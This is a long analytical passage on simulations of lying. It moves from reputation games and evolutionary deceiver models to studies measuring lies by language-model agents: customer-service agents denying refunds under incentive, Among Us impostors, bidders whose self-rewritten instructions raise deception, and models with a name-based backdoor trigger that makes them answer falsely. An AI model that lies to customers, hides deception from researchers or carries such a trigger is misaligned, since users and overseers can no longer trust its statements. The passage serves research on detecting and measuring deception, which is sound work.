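In the last row, the speaker's reputation hardly changes, but the hearer's record shrinks from the equivalent of 12 statements to about 8. In the middle row, the record shrinks to about 5. The hearer now thinks the speaker is either very honest or a liar. A single pair of numbers can only approximate this belief with a vague estimate, so later messages will change the hearer's opinion more easily.

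The effect is larger for a hearer that starts out hostile. If its record is (1, 23) and it gives the same message only an 8 percent chance of being honest, its new record is (0, 6.8). It still thinks the speaker is a liar, but based on about 7 statements instead of 24. Enßlin and colleagues point out that an agent accounting for surprise would give such a message much less credit.

### Which liars gained the best reputations

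Enßlin and colleagues used three agents in their main runs. Black had an honesty of 0.97, Cyan had 0.80, and Red was mostly dishonest (the paper lists its honesty as 0.27 in one place and 0.14 in another). The researchers ran each of Red's strategies 100 times.

| Red's strategy | How Red behaves | Red's reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Picks partners and topics at random and is sometimes honest | About 0.2 on average |
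| Deceptive | Lies in every message | About 0.4 |
| Manipulative | Always lies, and flatters agents with poor reputations | The highest average |
| Dominant | Always lies, and mostly praises itself to agents with good reputations | About 0.4, but the most often above 0.95 |
| Destructive | Always lies, never blushes, and attacks its enemies | About 0.45, slowly falling |

In the last three strategies, Red is also smart. When Enßlin and colleagues added one or two more agents, these strategies gained less, and the destructive one had the highest average.

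Red did better by lying every time than by lying most of the time. When it told the truth about itself, it admitted to a poor record, and hearers believed such confessions completely. This result depends on honesty being the only topic, since a truthful statement about something else would not reveal that the speaker usually lies.

Although Black almost never lied, its average reputation was only about 0.65 when Red was ordinary. In many runs its reputation was close to its true honesty, but in others it was around 0.33. Enßlin and colleagues call this distrust of an honest agent the Cassandra syndrome, after the prophet nobody believed. An honest agent says what it thinks even when everyone else disagrees, so its messages are surprising, while liars stay close to what their hearers believe. The agents also ignore the possibility that a speaker is misinformed, so they treat sincere disagreement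 as evidence of lying.

Liars could also come to believe their own inflated reputations. Red counts its own lies, so it has better evidence about its honesty than any other agent. But when others repeated Red's inflated reputation back to it, Red's opinion of itself rose too. After that, even its honest statements about itself were too favourable. They counted as honest under the definition in use, although they spread a false belief that Red's own lies had created.

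### Propaganda and the scale of surprise

In another set of runs, Red told three isolated agents 75 times that its record was (1000, 0), without blushing. Uncritical agents quickly came to think well of it. Ordinary agents that began with a poor or neutral opinion of Red trusted it even less at first. After five rounds, the propaganda had raised the median of their recent surprises. The same claim was now less surprising relative to that median, so they began to give it some credit and Red's reputation rose. It rose most with the agent that had been the most sceptical, because that agent had been the most surprised.

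Enßlin and colleagues write in their discussion that such agents eventually converted to the propaganda. In the isolated runs, however, Red's reputation stopped rising once the message contained nothing new, then fell again because the agents still thought that most of Red's messages were lies. The runs support the claim that repeated large lies can temporarily disable this method of detecting lies.

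Talking to other honest agents helped two of the three victims, who learned to trust each other and distrust Red. The third fell out with both and believed more of the propaganda than it had in isolation. When that third agent was smart, it eventually recognised the propaganda and persuaded the others to distrust Red as well.

Enßlin and colleagues warn that the runs are chaotic and that their numbers illustrate possible scenarios rather than prove anything. They set a caution parameter for constructing lies to 0.3 and found that lower values helped liars gain better reputations.

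### One propagandist among fifty agents

*Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to 50 agents whose honesty ranged from 0 to 1 in equal steps. It also let agents broadcast a message to several others. Ordinary agents preferred to talk to and about agents they already knew, and these choices formed the network.

In some runs, the least honest agent became what Kainz and colleagues call a mass influencing agent. It broadcasts praise of itself to agents with good reputations and privately flatters agents with poor reputations so that they will lie in its favour. It lies in every message, so its true honesty is 0.

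Kainz and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each of three types of network. Even an ordinary agent with an honesty of 0 ended up with a reputation of about 0.4. In small-world networks, where most agents belong to small groups joined by a few links, the propagandist commonly had a reputation above 0.6 and often above 0.95. In dense networks, where agents talk to everyone, its reputation usually ended between 0.5 and 0.95. In ring-like networks, its reputation sometimes got close to 1 but often fell below 0.2, depending on how many agents the propagandist reached directly.

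When the ordinary agents then chose their topics at random, the propagandist's reputation fell to about 0.1 in small-world and dense networks and about 0.2 in rings. The propagandist still took part in as many conversations as before, but the others spent more time discussing one another and learned whom to trust. In small-world networks, the propagandist's reputation dropped even when only a quarter of the agents chose random topics, and those agents judged it most accurately.

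Kainz and colleagues conclude that people could resist misinformation by diversifying the topics they engage with, but their simulation supports a narrower claim. Its only topics are the honesty of particular agents, so "diversifying" means gossiping about more of them, and every conversation yields evidence about somebody's reliability. Reading about a wider range of subjects would not provide that evidence. Choosing topics at random also worked only against a conspicuous liar. When the least honest agent was an ordinary one, its reputation rose towards 0.5 because most of the others never learned anything about it.

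### Deceivers in a public goods game

In the reputation game, agents keep the same strategy however badly they do. In *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021), agents can switch to strategies that earn more. They play a public goods game, in which each player chooses whether to contribute to a common pool. The program multiplies the contributions and divides the total equally among all players, including those who gave nothing.

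In this model, five agents from a population of 100 play at a time, each contribution is 1, and the multiplier is 3. If four players contribute, each player receives 3 × 4/5 = 2.4. Each contributor nets 1.4, while the fifth player keeps all 2.4. If the fifth had also contributed, everyone would have netted 2. Each player does better by not contributing, even though the group does best when everyone contributes.

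Sarkadi and colleagues interpret the pool as shared knowledge. Their agents can follow these strategies:

- Cooperators contribute, and pay a small tax to support those who punish.
- Defectors openly contribute nothing.
- Loners stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 0.3.
- Peer-punishers contribute, and pay to fine each defector.
- Pool-punishers contribute, and pay a fixed fee in advance for a system that fines defectors.
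- Deceivers contribute nothing but pretend that they did. Ordinary punishers can't fine them.
- Interrogators contribute, and pay to question agents and fine the deceivers they find.
- Hybrids combine an interrogator with one of the two kinds of punisher.

### Two psychological theories as costs

Truth-default theory holds that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. Sarkadi and colleagues represent this default with a single trust level for the whole population, equal to the share of agents who are not open defectors. This share includes deceivers because they look like cooperators.

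Interpersonal deception theory, which also supplied numbers for the car sale in the Jason program, describes deceiving someone as mental work that can give the deceiver away. The 2021 model uses three of its ideas. Communicative skill makes deception easier and is set at 0.5. Cognitive load is the effort of keeping up the pretence, and leakage is the evidence that the deceiver lets slip:

cognitive load = agents to convince × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill)

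leakage = interrogators × (1 − skill) × 0.8

The 0.8 is the fine for deception. The cost of deceiving is the sum of the two, multiplied by 4/99, the chance that any particular agent is among the deceiver's four fellow players.

Suppose the population has 40 cooperators, 20 deceivers, 20 defectors, 10 peer-punishers and 10 interrogators, and trust is 0.8. A deceiver has 80 agents to convince, because it also mistakes other deceivers for cooperators. The load is 80 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 8, and leakage is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4. Together they total 12, or about 0.48 per game. A contributor gives up 1, so an agent loses less by deceiving.

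The formulas express the two theories mathematically but omit part of truth-default theory. Under that theory, people stop assuming others are honest when they see evidence of deception, but in the model only open defection lowers trust. In a population of only deceivers, trust would be 1 and deceiving would carry no penalty, even though the pool would always be empty.

### What happened when deceivers entered

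Each run began with 100 defectors and lasted 100,000 games. The table gives average shares over 1,000 runs in which agents always copied the better strategy. Every population could also include cooperators, defectors and loners, and the loners make up the remainder.

| Other strategies available | Contributors of all kinds | Free-riders (defectors and deceivers) | Deceivers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
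| Peer-punishers, pool-punishers | 99.9% | 0% | None available |
| The same, with deceivers | 20% | 62% | 29% |
| Deceivers, pool-punishers, interrogators | 19% | 59% | 21% |
| Deceivers, peer-punishers, interrogators | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Deceivers, pool hybrids | 13% | 60% | 26% |
| Deceivers, peer hybrids | 77% | 16% | 6% |

Without deceivers, almost everyone became a peer-punisher. The formulas explain why this could not last once deception was possible. In a population of peer-punishers there are no defectors, so trust is 1 and the cognitive load is 0. The first deceiver therefore bears no load and keeps the 1 that everyone else contributes. Even in less trusting populations, the load never lowers a deceiver's payoff by more than about 0.5 per game with these settings, so deceiving always beats plain cooperation unless somebody investigates. McNally and Jackson (2013) also argue in *Cooperation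 creates selection for tactical deception* that cooperation itself favours deceivers.

Investigation works only when many agents do it. Each interrogator lowers the payoff from deceiving by about 0.016, so roughly 62 of the 100 agents must be interrogators before deceiving reduces an agent's payoff as much as contributing does. Separate interrogators never averaged more than about 5 percent of the population. Peer hybrids averaged 74 percent when agents always copied the better strategy, but only 18 percent when they copied it less reliably. In the latter case, free-riders outnumbered contributors by 49 percent to 28 percent.

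Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that decentralised regulation, in which agents investigate and punish case by case, can restore cooperation where a central institution fails. This result depends largely on how punishment costs are set in the model. Pool hybrids pay a fee of 0.7 in every game, even if nobody is free-riding, whereas peer hybrids pay only when there is someone to punish, so their costs almost vanish once they have suppressed free-riding. A central institution might do just as well if its costs also fell when there was less to inspect.

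When Sarkadi and colleagues raised the deceivers' skill to its maximum, deception took over even against peer hybrids. In the formulas, a perfectly skilled deceiver has no cognitive load and leaks nothing, so deceiving carries no penalty.

### Investigators with more theory of mind

The 2021 model represents the contest between deceiver and interrogator with a single number for skill. In a 2023 evolutionary model, the reasoning behind that skill matters, because investigators need one more level of theory of mind than the deceivers they investigate.

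Suppose a deceiver models an investigator's beliefs and so knows that she expects contributors to keep receipts. It forges one. If she considers only what the receipt shows, she will be fooled. To see through the forgery, she has to model what the deceiver thinks she believes, and realise that it would produce a receipt because it knows she looks for one. If the deceiver learns to anticipate that, it may leave the receipt slightly incomplete so that it looks less staged, and she needs another level of this reasoning to catch it.

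An agent with a further level could also plan the double bluff that was beyond Donald in the car sale.

### Lies sorted by who gains

Researchers can also classify lies by their payoffs to the speaker and hearer. A lie is black if it benefits the speaker at the hearer's expense, and spiteful if it harms both. An altruistic white lie benefits the hearer at the speaker's expense, and a Pareto white lie benefits both.

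A small sender-receiver game shows how selection affects each type of lie. A sender sees the roll of a die and announces a number, and a receiver guesses the roll. A liar announces one of the five wrong numbers at random. A believer guesses the announced number, and a disbeliever guesses one of the other five at random. The type of lie depends on who gains when the guess is wrong.

If more than one receiver in six is a believer, telling the truth produces more correct guesses than lying does. If fewer are believers, lying produces more, because most receivers avoid the announced number. Similarly, believing produces more correct guesses than disbelieving if more than one sender in six is honest. The outcomes follow from these two thresholds, assuming that agents switch to whatever pays better:

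| Type of lie | Who gains from a wrong guess | Liars | Believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Sender only | 83% | 17% |
| Altruistic white | Receiver only | 83% | 17% |
| Spiteful | Nobody | 0% | 100% |
| Pareto white | Both | 100% or 0% | 100% or 0% respectively |

For black and altruistic white lies, the figures are the shares at which nobody gains by switching strategy, though an actual run might cycle around those shares. The figures for spiteful lies are based on the assumption that at least one sender in six starts out honest and at least one receiver in six starts out believing. With Pareto white lies, a population can reach either of two outcomes, depending on where it starts and how quickly senders and receivers learn.

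The number of lies is a poor guide to deception in this game. With black lies, five statements in six are false, but the announced number is correct one time in six, the same as chance on a die. A receiver who knows this learns nothing from the statement and isn't misled by it. With Pareto white lies, the population may settle into a state where all senders tell the truth and all receivers disbelieve them and guess wrong, as in a double bluff.

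### When deception becomes cheating

The die game has a statement with a fixed meaning and a sender who knows it is false, but the public goods game has neither. A deceiver in the public goods game sends no message and has no beliefs, and the program never specifies what it claims to have contributed. It is a defector that gives up some of its payoff to hide its defection. Renaming deceivers "tax evaders" and interrogators "auditors" would not change any formula or result.

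Evolutionary models commonly simplify deceit by treating it as behaviour in a social dilemma. *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) takes this approach and distinguishes deceit that burdens the deceiver from deceit that barely does. A modeller can draw this distinction without specifying what anyone said.

Sarkadi and colleagues define deception as strategic behaviour that gains an advantage over others by imitating cooperation. When the public good is knowledge, they say, cooperating means sharing truthful information, so a deceiver pretends to contribute by sharing untruthful information. They follow a tradition of modelling complex social behaviour as emerging from very simple strategies, and they aim to find mechanisms that keep a society working rather than to describe how individuals deceive. Whether deceivers spread depends on the payoff from deceiving compared with the payoffs from the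 alternatives. If a lie's content affects that spread only by changing these payoffs, a model of the spread needs only the payoffs.

The reply is reasonable for questions about disguised free-riding, such as how much investigation it takes to make deceiving unprofitable. The signalling definitions also give it some support. They replace the intention to deceive with a benefit that explains why the signal persists, and the deceivers in this model spread because their disguise benefits them.

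The payout formula works less well for shared knowledge because it treats deceivers and defectors alike, as players who added nothing to the pool. A false entry in an encyclopedia is usually worse than a missing one, because readers may act on it. To include this damage, the modeller would have to let a false contribution reduce the value of the pool by an amount that depends on what it said and who believed it, so the model would again have to represent statements and hearers' beliefs.

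The Reputation Game Simulation already represents both, but its agents keep the same strategy throughout a run. Enßlin and colleagues suggest letting agents discover strategies themselves, to see when malicious ones would develop. Selection would then act on agents whose lies have content, and a researcher could check whether strategies spread by changing what other agents believe.

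## Detecting lies told by language-model agents

A researcher can count the lies in the Reputation Game Simulation by looking up the program's lie setting and the agent's stored beliefs. A language-model agent has no such setting and no variable that stores its beliefs, so the researcher must infer from its words and other evidence what it believed and whether it misstated that belief.

Researchers have used the facts in an agent's prompt, its answer to an earlier question, its written reasoning, its stated confidence, and its later actions as proxies for what it believes. Different proxies can lead to different conclusions about whether the same statement is a lie.

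### Facts in the prompt

The simplest approach is to assume that an agent believes what its prompt tells it. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* applies this approach to Among Us, a game in which a few players are secretly impostors. Impostors kill the other players, called crewmates, who hold meetings and vote to eject anyone they suspect. The paper covers 1,100 text-based games with four to eight players, all controlled by Llama 3.2, a family of models Meta released in 2024. Each agent's prompt gave its role and surroundings, and the program logged its moves. If an impostor kills someone in one room and then claims to have been in another, the log shows that the claim is false and that the impostor had the information to know it.

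The researchers used another language model, Gemini, to label what agents said in meetings. One set of labels came from speech act theory, which classifies utterances by what the speaker does with them. About 98 percent of messages were directives, such as proposals to check a certain room. Representatives, which assert that something is true, made up 1.7 percent of the impostors' messages and 0.5 percent of the crewmates'. The other set came from interpersonal deception theory. Of the messages Gemini labelled deceptive, 91.2 percent were equivocation (vague or noncommittal language), 2.2 percent were falsification and 0.7 percent were concealment. Gemini could not classify the rest.

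The researchers conclude that the agents preferred ambiguity to outright lies. But a proposal to check a room is neither true nor false, so it can't be a lie on the traditional definition, even if it misleads. If only one or two messages in a hundred assert anything, lies will be rare however dishonest the agents are. The share of assertions that were false would be a better test. The finding that 98 percent of messages were directives is also doubtful. If the classifier had found that many in each of three runs, the runs would have agreed on at least 94 percent of messages, but they agreed on only 41 percent.

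The equivocation figure may include honest messages, because the published categories have no place for them and the results cover crewmates as well as impostors. One example of equivocation is a player who admits to having been near the storage room but claims not to have seen much. An impostor who had just killed someone there would be misleading the others, while a crewmate who had seen nothing would be telling the truth. Classifying such a message as deceptive therefore requires checking what the speaker knew.

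Agents equivocated more often in games with more ejections, which the researchers attribute to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings. If the researchers counted equivocations per game, the total would rise even if the agents became no more evasive. None of the three strategies reliably predicted who won.

An agent may overlook or misread a relevant fact even when its prompt contains it. If it makes a false statement as a result, that statement is a mistake, but researchers can't distinguish it from a lie by reading the log.

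### Checking knowledge before offering an incentive

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses this problem by first checking what the model knows. Its test, KnownLieBench, casts a model as a customer-service agent for a fictional company. In one case, the customer is entitled to a refund to a payment card, but the company would rather keep the money. Before the conversation, the researchers give the model the policy and the customer's record, then ask whether the customer is entitled to the refund. They score the conversation only if the model answers correctly.

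Each case is run with three prompts. One gives the agent a private business reason to prefer the company's outcome but doesn't mention lying. Another tells it to deny the customer's entitlement and invent an explanation. The third, a control, gives it no conflicting incentive. The customer is also a language model, which starts with high, medium or low trust in the agent and can look up the policy. A judging model then searches the transcript for false claims, and a program counts a lie only if the words the judge quotes appear in the transcript.

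The researchers tested 18 models on 112 cases in eight areas, including airline refunds and debt collection. The main results cover only the 64 cases in which the customer had a valid entitlement. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of scored conversations that contained a false claim, averaged over the three trust levels.

| Model | Control | Incentive only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
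| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 36.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 12.5 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1 | 53.1 | 86.4 |

Across all 18 models, the average lying rate was 24 to 25 percent when models had only an incentive to lie and about 69 percent when they were instructed to lie. MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied at similar rates when instructed to, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied often when it had just the incentive. A test that only instructed models to lie would have missed this difference.

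The knowledge check covers only one proposition, whether the customer is entitled to the remedy. An agent can admit the entitlement and then invent a fee or a deadline that the researchers never asked about. For 15 of the models, the researchers separated the conversations in which the agent disclosed the customer's option at some point. These contained about a third of the lies told under the incentive. Without them, the rate falls from 21.9 to 14.7 percent. The lower figure isn't an exact measure of lies about the entitlement either, since an agent may deny a refund at first and concede it later.

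If an agent were simply mistaken about the invented fees, it should make the same mistake without an incentive, but the control rate never exceeded 2.1 percent. This is good evidence that the incentive caused most of the false claims. It does not show that the agents believed those claims were false, because an agent under pressure to save money might assert a fee without considering whether it exists. Such a claim would be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, and would raise the rate just as lying would.

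The check also takes place at a different time from the conversation, so it shows that a model can work out the entitlement, but not that it did so again while talking to the customer. In a small side study of two models, the researchers decoded from the models' internal states how far they leaned towards "yes" on whether a customer was eligible. This leaning was weaker at the moment of answering when the prompt told the models to deny eligibility. The researchers warn against treating it as a measure of belief. It would probably weaken in any model about to write "no", whatever the model believed.

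The customer's trust hardly changed how often agents lied, but it affected how often the lies succeeded. Among the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, about 18 percent of lies to low-trust customers succeeded, compared with 58 percent of lies to high-trust customers. In most areas, a lie counted as successful if the customer didn't detect it and didn't get the remedy. A measure based on the hearer, such as belief misalignment, would probably record much more deception with high-trust customers, even though agents lied to both groups about equally often.

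### Written reasoning and stated confidence

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model calls an answer false in its reasoning and plans to give it anyway, the reasoning seems to reveal both what the model believes and what it intends. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model as a monitor to read each question, the reasoning and the answer, and decide whether the response was an attempt to mislead. The monitor's instructions excluded ordinary errors and deceptive plans that the first model had considered but rejected.

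They also asked the models to rate their own answers from 0 to 1 on belief (how likely the answer was to be correct) and commitment (how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged). When they asked Qwen3-32B for false but honest-sounding answers to 100 ethical dilemmas, its deceptive answers averaged 0.07 for belief and 0.44 for commitment. When they also asked it to sound as certain as possible, commitment rose to 0.85 while belief fell slightly, to 0.05. Asking only how "confident" the model was might therefore have measured either belief or commitment.

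The two ratings also differed when nobody asked for a false answer. Asad and colleagues gave models scenarios with conflicting motives or outside pressure. For Qwen and GLM-4.7-Flash, average commitment was 0.03 to 0.31 higher than average belief in the responses that the monitor classified as deceptive. Average commitment was slightly lower than average belief in the other responses.

Commitment minus belief resembles Jung's degree of a lie, which is assertion minus belief. But belief alone was better at identifying deceptive responses. In a randomly chosen pair of Qwen responses, one deceptive and one not, the deceptive one had the lower belief rating 88 percent of the time in one set of scenarios and 86 percent in the other. It had the lower commitment rating only 73 and 72 percent of the time. This supports Marsili's view that insincerity and commitment need separate measures. Commitment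 still matters for the harm a lie may do. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same question, 78 percent of the time they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

The monitor relies on the model's reasoning, and the belief rating comes from the same response, so the two may agree because the model writes consistently. To test this, Asad and colleagues showed the models their answers again without the original instructions or ratings. Qwen and GLM gave their deceptive answers an average belief rating between 0.16 and 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for their other answers. This amounts to a knowledge check after the answer and suggests the low ratings don't depend entirely on the original prompt. Asad and colleagues still describe the ratings as reports rather than verified beliefs.

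Asad and colleagues also found models for which two stand-ins for belief, prior knowledge and stated confidence, conflict. Other researchers had trained these models to answer factual questions correctly unless the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. With the trigger, versions of Gemma and Qwen gave false answers and rated their belief in them at 0.84 and 0.87. Asad and colleagues say the models behave as though they believe these answers. But without the trigger, the same models answer at least 90 percent of the questions correctly. A researcher who checked prior knowledge, as in KnownLieBench, would therefore conclude that the models know the truth and are lying, while one who relied on their stated confidence would conclude that the false answers are sincere mistakes. Choosing between these conclusions requires deciding whether a model's beliefs can change when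 an irrelevant detail is added to the prompt.

### Declared intentions and later actions

When an agent announces what it will do, a researcher can avoid questions about its inner state by comparing the announcement with what the agent then does. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, in a game with 20 agents, all controlled by gpt-5-mini. The agents build industry and armies, which use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if the biosphere runs out. Each turn, an agent can attack one neighbour. If it has the larger army, it wins and takes some of the neighbour's industry.

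In some runs, agents could tell their neighbours whom they would attack in the next turn, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents did, and sorted them into five types:

| Type | Declaration | Next action | Counted as a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest peace | No attack | No attack | No |
| Honest threat | Attack B | Attacks B | No |
| Bluff | Attack B | No attack | Yes |
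| Diversion | Attack B | Attacks C | Yes |
| Backstab | No attack | Attacks B | Yes |

By this count, 44 percent of declarations were dishonest when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65 percent when agents were told they could lie. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17 to 34 percent of declarations. Backstabs made up at most about 2 percent. By subtraction, bluffs rose from roughly 26 to 30 percent.

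The method treats a broken declaration as a false report of the agent's intention, but an agent can break a declaration that it made sincerely. Suppose agent A has an army of 5 and announces an attack on B, which has an army of 3. B believes the threat and builds its army up to 7. A would now lose, so it does not attack. The study counts this as a bluff, although A intended to attack when it made the announcement.

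Runs with declarations averaged 334 attacks, or about eight per turn over 40 turns, so the best target probably often changed from one turn to the next. Another agent might also destroy the announced target first, and none of the five types covers that case. A language model may also have had no plan. It will name a target if the prompt asks for a declaration, and it may choose again from scratch when it attacks. Such a declaration is closer to bullshit than to a lie. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, because the program showed each agent its own previous declaration.

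Comparing the two conditions gives better evidence of lying than either percentage alone. Permission to lie gives an agent no obvious reason to change its mind more often or to plan less. If changes of mind and lack of planning were equally common in both conditions, the extra 21 percentage points would be deliberate misstatements. Permission may also have led agents to treat declarations as moves in a game of bluff, which raises the separate question of whether a permitted bluff is a lie.

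Bhandary and colleagues interpret the small number of backstabs as reluctance to betray a promise of peace. But they count backstabs as a share of all declarations (up to 2 percent), when the relevant measure is the share of peace declarations that agents broke. If only 4 percent of declarations promised peace, backstabs at 2 percent would mean that agents broke half their promises. Threats are also more likely than promises to provoke the target into arming itself, so sincere threats may fail more often than sincere promises.

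To help separate these explanations, the researcher could copy the agent's conversation at the time of the declaration, ask the copy several times what it plans to do next turn, and then discard the copy so that the question does not affect the agent's play. The table shows how the answers would change the verdict when an agent announces an attack on B.

| Private answers | Next action | Likely explanation | Verdict from the declaration alone |
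|---|---|---|---|
| Attack C | Attacks C | Lie | Lie |
| Attack B | Attacks C | Change of mind | Lie |
| A different target each time | Attacks C | No settled plan | Lie |
| Attack C | Attacks B | Lie, then a change of mind | Honest |

In the last row, the agent resembles Pablo Ibbieta, whose lie turned out to be true. The private answers could be false too, but an agent has less reason to mislead a questioner who has no part in the game. A researcher could also rerun the next turn with the neighbours' armies and industry unchanged. If the agent still attacked someone other than its declared target, changed circumstances would not explain the switch. To test whether the agent wanted to influence its neighbours, the researcher could tell it that nobody would hear the declaration and see whether it still named the wrong target.

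The same ambiguity affects the agents. In some runs, Bhandary and colleagues showed each agent how often its neighbours' past declarations had matched their actions. An agent that used this reputation record to decide whom to trust would trust a neighbour less for declaring a plan sincerely and later changing it, just as the player in the coin simulation distrusted an honest but mistaken magician. Bhandary and colleagues included the record partly because of Curvo's *The Traitors* (2025), which they describe as a social-deduction simulation where trust and deception develop over repeated interaction. The record left the overall rate of broken declarations largely unchanged.

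The study is also inconsistent about the effect of telling agents how much of the biosphere was left. The introduction says that this lowered the rate of lying, but in the detailed results the rate was 65 to 70 percent with or without the information. Only the mix of lies changed, with fewer diversions and more bluffs when agents were told.

### Lies per statement and lies per session

The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters report from September 2026, described agents that lied about their capabilities to win a simulated business tender. The agents ran on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Digital Trends, summarising the same investigation, reported that agents made at least one false claim in 84 to 88 percent of sessions, and that deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points after the agents learned from earlier rounds.

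These figures match the results in *Evolving Deception* by Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026). In their simulation, two agents bid for a contract. Each agent's prompt describes its real abilities, limitations, costs and timelines. A client model chooses the winner based on the agents' public statements, and an auditing model compares those statements with the private descriptions. After a session, an agent can reflect on it and rewrite its own instructions. In the sessions that the press reported, nobody had given the agents permission to deceive.

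Ying and colleagues measured deception in three ways. The table shows each measure before and after the agents rewrote their instructions.

| Model | Sessions with a falsehood | False claims per session | Turns with deceptive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 | 44% → 56% |
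| GPT-5 | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 | 64% → 78% |

The 84 to 88 percent reported in the press is a share of sessions, while the reported rise of 12 to 20 points is in the share of turns. For the three Chinese models, the share of sessions rose by only 4 to 8 points, and the number of false claims per session rose by 3 to 13 percent. The two press figures can't be added together, since Qwen's 88 percent plus its 16-point rise would make 104 percent.

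A session counts as deceptive if it contains a single falsehood, so longer sessions have more chances to qualify. Suppose an agent makes n statements in a session, and each has the same probability p of being a lie. If the statements are independent, meaning that one lie makes another neither more nor less likely, then:

P(at least one lie in the session) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent lies in each statement independently with probability p = 0.1, the probability that all 20 statements in a session are true is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. About 88 percent of its sessions therefore contain at least one lie, even though 90 percent of its statements are honest.

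| Statements per session | Sessions with at least one lie, if 10% of statements are lies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 40 | 99% |

Readers can therefore infer little from a session rate of 88 percent about how often an agent lies unless they also know the number of statements. Five statements per session, each with a 35 percent chance of being a lie, would also produce this rate. An agent that doubled the length of its bids could appear less honest without lying more often per statement.

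Independence is a strong assumption. An agent that has lied about its experience may need more lies to support the first, and some contracts give an agent more reason to lie than others. Lies then cluster in certain sessions, which lowers the share of sessions that contain a lie. In the extreme case, an agent lies in every statement of one session in ten and never in the rest, so its rate is 10 percent whether we count statements or sessions. If it instead told exactly 2 lies in every session of 20 statements, 10 percent of its statements and 100 percent of its sessions would be dishonest.

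The formula also helps explain why the session rates in the tender rose so little, since a large increase in lying can produce only a small increase in a rate already near its maximum. If Qwen's bids had three parts, each with an independent 52 percent chance of containing a falsehood, 89 percent of sessions would contain at least one. Raising the chance to 68 percent would raise the session rate to 97 percent. The division into three parts is an assumption, but the published "turns" do seem to be smaller than whole bids. Ying and colleagues describe the initial sessions as single-turn, with one proposal from each agent, so if a turn were a whole proposal, the share of deceptive turns would equal the share of deceptive sessions.

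Counting false claims instead of deceptive turns can even reverse a conclusion. In another experiment, Ying and colleagues told agents to favour honest strategies when rewriting their instructions. About 40 percent of turns then contained deception, compared with 82 percent for Gemini without this guidance. But Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, up from about 3.7 without the guidance. Ying and colleagues take the higher count as a sign that honest agents need more rhetorical effort to win, but they define the measure as the number of distinct deceptive claims.

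These counts don't show that the agents believed their claims were false, so Ying and colleagues also asked the agents whether they had been deceptive. Agents that had rewritten their instructions with no guidance, or with guidance towards honesty, admitted every case the auditor found. After guidance towards deception, Gemini admitted only 67 percent of cases and Qwen 70 percent. Ying and colleagues call this self-deception, but an agent instructed to mislead might also mislead the researcher who asks.

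## Whether a measure picks out lying and deception

When an auditing model counts the false claims in a bid, researchers call the result a rate of deception. Whether that name fits depends on construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named for. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted rather than of the test itself. A count of false claims could therefore be valid as a measure of misinformation but not of lying.

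A measure must first be reliable, giving similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Lin describes language models whose moral preferences often reversed when researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". But a reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Lin also discusses a stricter view, on which a score is valid only if the system has the attribute being measured and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score. A modeller whose agents have stored beliefs can test this directly. If a dealer's credence that a car is sound goes from 0.1 to 0.9 while his words stay the same, a measure of lying should change, but a count of false statements will not.

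### Agreement and separation

A good measure of deception should agree with human judgement and with other measures. It should also separate deception from honest error, ignorance and joking. Agreement is easier to show. Belief misalignment, for example, correlated at 0.79 with human ratings. But dialogues with few jokes or honest mistakes can't show whether a measure would confuse either with deception.

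The table shows why separation is harder. In every row, a dealer tells a buyer that a faulty car is sound.

| Case | Is the statement false? | Does the dealer think it false? | Does the buyer's belief become less accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He lies to a trusting buyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He is honestly mistaken | Yes | No | Yes |
| He has no idea and guesses | Yes | No | Yes |
| He is joking, and the buyer knows it | Yes | Yes | No |
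| He lies to a buyer who knows better | Yes | Yes | No |

The dealer lies in the first and last rows, but no column has "yes" in only those two. The mistaken dealer and the guessing dealer have the same answers in every column, though storing the dealer's credence would distinguish them. The joke and the failed lie also have the same answers, but recording beliefs about the car in more detail wouldn't distinguish them, because they differ in what the dealer wanted the buyer to believe. A measure that ignores intention must therefore count both as lies or neither.

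### What ordinary people call a lie

Agreement with human judgement is only useful if people agree about what a lie is. Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying* (2015), tested this with a story like Sartre's about the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta. Federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, so he tells them she is at the grocery store, where she happens to be.

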